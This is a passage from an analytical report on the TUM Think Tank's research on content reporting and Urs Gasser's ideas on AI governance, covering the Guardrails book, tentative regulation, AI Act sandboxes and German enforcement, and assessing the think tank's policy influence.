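Platforms often act only after someone reports a post. Meta said in January 2025 that it would rely more on such reports for less serious violations. To study the people who make them, Quint and colleagues surveyed 699 people who had used REspect!, a German reporting service. REspect! is the country's first "trusted flagger" under the DSA, so platforms must give its reports priority.

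Half of these people had been to a protest in the past year and 84 percent had signed a petition. They were also more educated than the general population, much further left and more concerned with protection from harm. Only 18 percent had reported an attack on themselves, while 39 percent had reported attacks on groups they did not belong to. Asked why they reported content, 35 percent called it their civic duty. Many had turned to REspect! because they thought Facebook or X would do nothing.

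The results call for caution because only about 5 to 11 percent of the people invited each month took part, and they were probably the most committed. Opponents of trusted flaggers also attacked the service during the study, and the researchers had to discard 156 fake responses. Still, the political difference from the German public is large. A platform that waits for reports lets a small and unusual group decide which posts it looks at first, even if that group acts for good reasons. The paper recommends making reporting easier and more transparent so that more kinds of people use it.

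### Workshops and regulation

The researchers have presented this work to people who could use it. Their two-day research workshop in October 2023 included a panel with Benjamin Brake of the federal digital ministry, Friedrich Enders of TikTok and Teresa Ott, the Bavarian justice system's hate speech officer, according to the TUM Think Tank's programme (2023).

A more practical workshop, on toxic speech, followed on 5 and 6 December 2024 (dates from Quint, *Teaching & Workshops*). The partners included the Bavarian justice ministry, the state's media regulator BLM, bidt and two civil society organisations, das NETTZ and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue Germany. Quint helped run a session on reporting harmful content, where participants looked at the work of REspect! and the survey of its users and discussed how to get platforms to respond. bidt's *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025) confirms that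 bidt discussed its own studies with the think tank and BLM, probably at this event. Those studies had found that few people knew how to report abuse, many thought reporting was useless, and women in particular were withdrawing from political engagement.

In May 2025 the lab and das NETTZ took the ten-country data to re:publica, a digital culture conference in Berlin. *Protecting People or Free Speech?* (Wasserbach and Quint, 2025) describes a planned exercise in which each group would study one country's preferences and then decide how to moderate real posts for users there.

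These accounts include no example of a ministry, regulator or platform making a decision because of the research. The DSA can't be one, because the EU adopted it in 2022, before the lab had published its main findings. The law did influence the research, by giving REMODE its subject and giving REspect! the status that made its users worth studying. The findings could help regulators to judge risk assessments, for instance when a platform argues that its users don't want hate speech removed. So far, the clearest evidence of influence on policy is that Bavarian officials helped to organise a workshop where they could hear about the results.

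## Urs Gasser's view of AI governance and the think tank's part in AI policy

Urs Gasser began writing about how to govern AI years before he founded the think tank. His texts consistently favour rules that people can revise as they learn more, and they are the best guide to what he wants from AI policy.

### Three layers of rules

In *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017), Gasser and the Brazilian computer scientist Virgilio Almeida concluded that simple orders from the state would not be enough to govern AI. Developers understand AI systems far better than consumers or lawmakers do, people disagree about which uses are acceptable, and traditional lawmaking struggles with such an uncertain and complex technology. Gasser and Almeida proposed dividing the problem into layers, as engineers do with computer networks, so that people can work on one part without first settling all the others.

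The technical layer, at the bottom, consists of data and algorithms, along with standards for things such as accuracy and whether outsiders can audit a system. The ethical layer above it contains principles for all kinds of AI, many of them drawn from human rights. In the social and legal layer at the top, countries create institutions and allocate responsibility. One such institution is a public body that could define AI, certify systems and shield some research from strict liability (liability without fault).

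If an insurer's AI system charges people more because of their age or gender, an auditor working on the technical layer can find out which variables raise the price. Gasser and Almeida treat such pricing as a breach of the ethical principle of equal treatment. A law could then ban it and make someone responsible for checking. But insurers routinely charge young drivers more because they have more accidents, and many people accept this. In the layered model, this disagreement belongs to the ethical layer, but the model includes no method for resolving it.

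Gasser and Almeida suggested starting with standards and principles and passing laws on mature applications later. The EU did much of this in the opposite order, adopting the AI Act in 2024 and leaving standards organisations to spell out many of the requirements.

### What a guardrail is

In *Guardrails* (2024), Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, wrote about people who make decisions with the help of AI. They define a guardrail as any means by which society shapes an individual's decision. It can affect what the person knows (a food label), how they weigh the options (a waiting period) or how firmly the choice binds them (a right to cancel). Laws, professional habits, customs and software can all serve as guardrails. Like the rail beside a road, a guardrail marks a limit that a determined person can still cross.

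This is broader than the usual meaning in AI, where guardrails are measures that make a chatbot less likely to produce false or offensive text. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who reviewed the book for *Science*, had expected it to cover these measures too, but explained in a blog post also titled *Guardrails* that it does not (Bryson, 2024).

The book opens with a mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, while their automatic collision warning system told them to climb. The system on the other aircraft, a cargo plane, told its crew to descend. The Russian captain obeyed the controller, and everyone on both planes died. Pilots must now follow the warning system even if a controller contradicts it.

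Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger reject the conclusion that machines should decide, although the Überlingen collision looks like a good argument for it. They think the kind of decision a guardrail encourages matters more than whether the guardrail is technical or social. The collision fits their view better than it first appears to, because the remedy was a clear rule for pilots, who can still physically disobey it. It also shows that discretion is dangerous when two crews have only seconds to coordinate, so both should follow the system's instructions.

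Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger want guardrails to empower individuals, be rooted in society and encourage learning. The Berkman Klein Center's *Guardrails*, an announcement of their book's launch at Harvard, mentions four design principles. The fourth is presumably self-restraint, which has its own chapter in the book.

Much of their case for leaving people a choice is about learning. An AI system learns from past data, so it works best while the future resembles the past. If nobody can depart from its advice, outdated advice is much harder to detect. According to *Book review* (Fuxreiter, 2024), they apply this argument to false information online, warning that AI filters look like an easy solution but could make society less adaptable.

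People can also lose skills they stop using. In a talk summarised by Boye, Mayer-Schönberger blamed the crash of a Korean airliner on pilots who had lost the ability to decide to land manually. He also objected to chips that stop a car from breaking the speed limit, and preferred measures that leave the decision to the driver. This objection is harder to accept, because the people a speeding driver might kill have no say in the decision.

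### Applying the idea to a mortgage

When banks use AI to assess mortgage applications, the system can discriminate by race. The Kirkus review of *Guardrails* cites a case in which an algorithm rejected applications because the applicants were Black.

If the system rejected people automatically, it would be, in the book's terms, a wall. The bank could make it a guardrail by showing a loan officer the recommendation and the main reasons for it, and letting the officer overrule it after writing down why. The applicant would also receive the reasons and could ask someone else to review the decision.

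The bank would then learn whether some of the people it would have turned away repay their loans, which it can't learn if rejection is automatic. Suppose the system recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants, officers approve 100 of them anyway, and 97 repay. If the bank's other borrowers do about equally well, the system was probably too strict with people like those 100. The bank would still know little about the other 900, since the officers presumably picked the most promising cases, but it would have good reason to re-examine the system.

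Discretion has drawbacks too. Loan officers may share the prejudices of the people whose past decisions trained the system, or be too busy to question its recommendations. The bank would have to check the officers as well, for example by comparing how often they overrule the system for different groups of applicants.

### Criticism of the book

Bryson enjoyed the book and shared the concern it raises about companies turning limits on people's behaviour into inflexible software. Kirkus Reviews was less enthusiastic, calling the book dense and academic and warning that readers looking for a single model of regulation would be disappointed.

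Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger had already said in their first chapter that they were not offering a detailed blueprint. That is a fair answer for a book of ideas, but it doesn't help a legislator decide exactly when a human may overrule a machine. Mayer-Schönberger came closest to addressing this at a Swiss event on AI regulation, where someone asked why people always call for laws instead of discussing principles. According to SATW's *Regulating AI*, he cited the book and called for flexible standards at different levels. The legislator must still choose between a firm rule and a flexible one.

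AI agents pose a further difficulty, because the book is mainly about people who make decisions with technical help. The book's principles could still guide the limits that people set for an agent in advance, but overrides like the loan officer's would play a much smaller part.

### Rules that lawmakers can change

Gasser viewed the EU's AI law favourably from early on. In the *Science* editorial *An EU landmark for AI governance* (2023), he called the European Parliament's draft the most ambitious framework so far and urged AI researchers to prepare for its effects.

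A year later, in *Governing AI With Intelligence*, Gasser (2024) compared the world's AI rules to a rainforest. A chart in the essay sorts US and European bills by what they would do. Of its 437 entries, 242 involve regulation, 102 generating knowledge and 93 supporting AI. A bill with several elements counts more than once. Gasser thought nobody had enough evidence about which rules work, so he recommended "tentative governance", in which rules should be easy to update or revoke and developers should be able to test new applications in controlled spaces where some rules don't apply.

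Gasser thought countries could make parts of their systems compatible, such as the tools for assessing risks, but did not expect them to adopt the same law. In a *Foreign Policy* essay, Gasser conceded that differing rules raise costs. The Berkman Klein Center's *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation* (2024) summarises the essay's conclusion that experimenting is right as long as regulators can learn from one another.

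In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act, much of which did not yet apply. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger responded in February 2026 with an essay in The Regulatory Review, *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, which criticised both sides of the debate for being too sure of themselves. They wrote that AI lawmakers could make the same kind of mistake as authorities in the early days of steam trains, who worried that passengers would suffocate at over 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

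Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger also rejected waiting until the problems are clearer, which they compared to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. Lawmakers get more than one chance, so they can act now, study the results and adjust. The two admitted that this is difficult in practice, because agreement on a law is hard to reach and institutions tend to prefer stability.

According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment to the EU's AI law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These systems are used in sensitive areas such as education and law enforcement.

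Lawmakers made this revision before the high-risk duties had started to apply, so it was not based on experience with them. They may have learned that companies and authorities weren't ready, but they were also under pressure from the Trump administration, as Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger noted. Making a law easy to correct also makes it easy to weaken, and their essay offers no test for whether a change corrects a law or weakens it. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger also did not take a position on postponing the high-risk duties.

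### Gasser's ideas in the labs

Some of the think tank's projects come close to the principles in *Guardrails*. Two of them try to help young people make better choices without deciding for them. InstaClone, a controllable imitation of Instagram for schools, shows pupils how a social media feed works and what happens to their data. Hochschule für Politik München reports that the team tested it with teachers and turned a prototype into a usable product within a year. In the other project, researchers held nine workshops with more than 170 people aged 11 to 18 to learn how they use and shape their feeds, then began designing lessons based on the results.

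The resemblance to Gasser's theory may be a coincidence. Doris Holzberger, Tilman Michaeli and Jürgen Pfeffer, specialists in learning, computing education and computational social science, led InstaClone, and Anna Keune led the workshops. The Hochschule für Politik München justifies working with users mainly on the practical ground that the solutions then fit their needs better, and many researchers with no interest in Gasser's theory would say the same.

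The training courses for officials and the AI Governance Clinic in Thailand are more clearly connected to Gasser, who argues in a 2024 essay that the ability to put rules into practice is often as important as the policy itself. Gasser was also directly involved in the Thai project.

The think tank's other labs have their own agendas. They work in similar ways but don't share a theory of regulation. Mobilität.Leben studied travel, and the Content Moderation Lab measures what people want platforms to do, which may be quite different from what Gasser would recommend. Stefan Wurster's urban lab grew out of research on how democracies can become more sustainable.

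### Gasser's advisory posts

Gasser has advised many governments and international organisations. TUM lists the main posts in its staff profile, though mostly without dates.

| Body | Gasser's role | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| German Digital Council under Angela Merkel | Member | Before the think tank |
| Colombian president's expert commission on AI | Member | Past, dates not given |
| OECD, UNICEF and UNESCO | Adviser | Current, start not given |
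| Thailand's international advisory panel on AI governance | Chair | Current, start not given |
| US National Academies' working group on generative AI | Member | Current, start not given |

Merkel left office in December 2021, three months before the think tank launched its first lab, so Gasser's place on the Digital Council cannot be evidence of the think tank's influence. It may help explain why ministries were willing to work with the new organisation so soon. Gasser also holds the other posts personally, so they don't show that anyone wanted the think tank's research.

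Gasser is also part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) names Gasser and Mark Esposito as contributors to a Forum white paper that offers strategies to policymakers and regulators. Because the white paper has several contributors, it is hard to know how much of it reflects Gasser's views.

According to TUM's profile, Gasser also launched a Global Tech Policy Practice, but the profile does not describe it. The name would fit the work of his chair, which assists government agencies in Latin America and Asia and works with UNESCO, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union.

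Bavaria's science minister, Markus Blume, visited the think tank on 6 February 2024. According to TUM, he discussed the Quantum Social Lab and the Generative AI Task Force with Gasser, Siewert and two colleagues. TUM does not report any decision after the visit.

### Sandboxes and German enforcement

Regulatory sandboxes are the part of the AI Act closest to Gasser's ideas. They are supervised trials that should take place in conditions as close as possible to the real world, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. The Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur has run a pilot project to simulate one.

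Gasser recommended sandboxes in 2024 and took part in a webinar on a Brazilian pilot, and the task force discussed sandboxes with foreign governments. But the Commission had already included them in its first proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, so the EU didn't get the idea from the think tank. Later advice could still have affected the details. The European Parliament's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) notes that the Commission published draft rules for sandboxes in December 2025 and invited comments until January.

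The most detailed proposals on German enforcement come from Monsees and Fuß, two researchers at the chair of Dirk Heckmann, a founding member of the task force. Their June 2026 policy brief, *The AI Act in Germany*, examines a bill that would make the Bundesnetzagentur the main supervisor. The financial regulator BaFin would supervise AI in finance, including the system in the mortgage example if it fell under the Act. An independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur would handle sensitive uses such as border control, but each federal state would supervise AI used by its own authorities.

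If the police in Bavaria and Hesse bought the same system, two authorities would supervise it and could interpret the law differently. Monsees and Fuß accept this division because the German constitution protects the states' autonomy. They want a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to publish uniform guidance to keep the differences small. Germany should have named its authorities by 2 August 2025, but the bill was still in the legislative process on 27 May 2026.

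Gasser wants sandboxes where developers and regulators can find out about risks with some rules lifted. Monsees and Fuß also support sandboxes, but as a way to help companies comply with the rules, particularly small firms and university spin-offs. A regulator could do both, but a start-up that needs approval quickly may have little interest in an open-ended experiment. The Institut für Europäische Politik, a Berlin research institute, published their brief, which does not mention the think tank.

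### The Paris roadmap

Around the time governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit in February 2025, a group of TUM professors led by Gjergji Kasneci proposed a roadmap for making Europe a leader in AI. According to TUM's *Turning Regulatory Foresight into Tech Leadership*, they called for more semiconductor and high-performance computing capacity, incentives for smaller companies, and partnerships between industry and universities to keep skilled people. They also wanted transparent audits and a European AI Coordination Council to streamline governance.

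Kasneci is another founding member of the task force, but TUM's account presents the roadmap as the work of professors and doesn't mention the think tank. Without other evidence, the roadmap should not count as a think tank product. It also puts more emphasis than Gasser does on industrial strength and less on how regulators learn. TUM names no government that adopted any of the proposals.

The table classifies the main items by the strongest evidence available for each. A "seat" means that someone had a chance to advise or talk to decision-makers.

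| Item | Who was responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* editorial on the AI Act, 2023 | Gasser | Text |
| Federal and state parliamentary hearings, 2023 | Task force members | Seat |
| OECD review of German AI policy | Task force members | Seat |
| AI Governance Clinic in Thailand | Task force members and Thai partners | Seat, and probably a contribution to a new advisory centre |
| Minister Blume's visit, 2024 | Think tank | Seat |
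| World Economic Forum white paper, 2024 | Gasser and others | Text |
| Paris roadmap, 2025 | TUM professors | Text |
| Essay on revising the AI Act, 2026 | Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger | Text |
| Brief on German enforcement, 2026 | Monsees and Fuß | Text |

Only the Thailand item has a plausible link to a change in how a government works. The German and EU items lack evidence of influence, such as a committee report that adopts a member's proposal or a draft law that changed after a hearing. Even a close match between advice and law, as with the sandboxes, would not show influence by itself.
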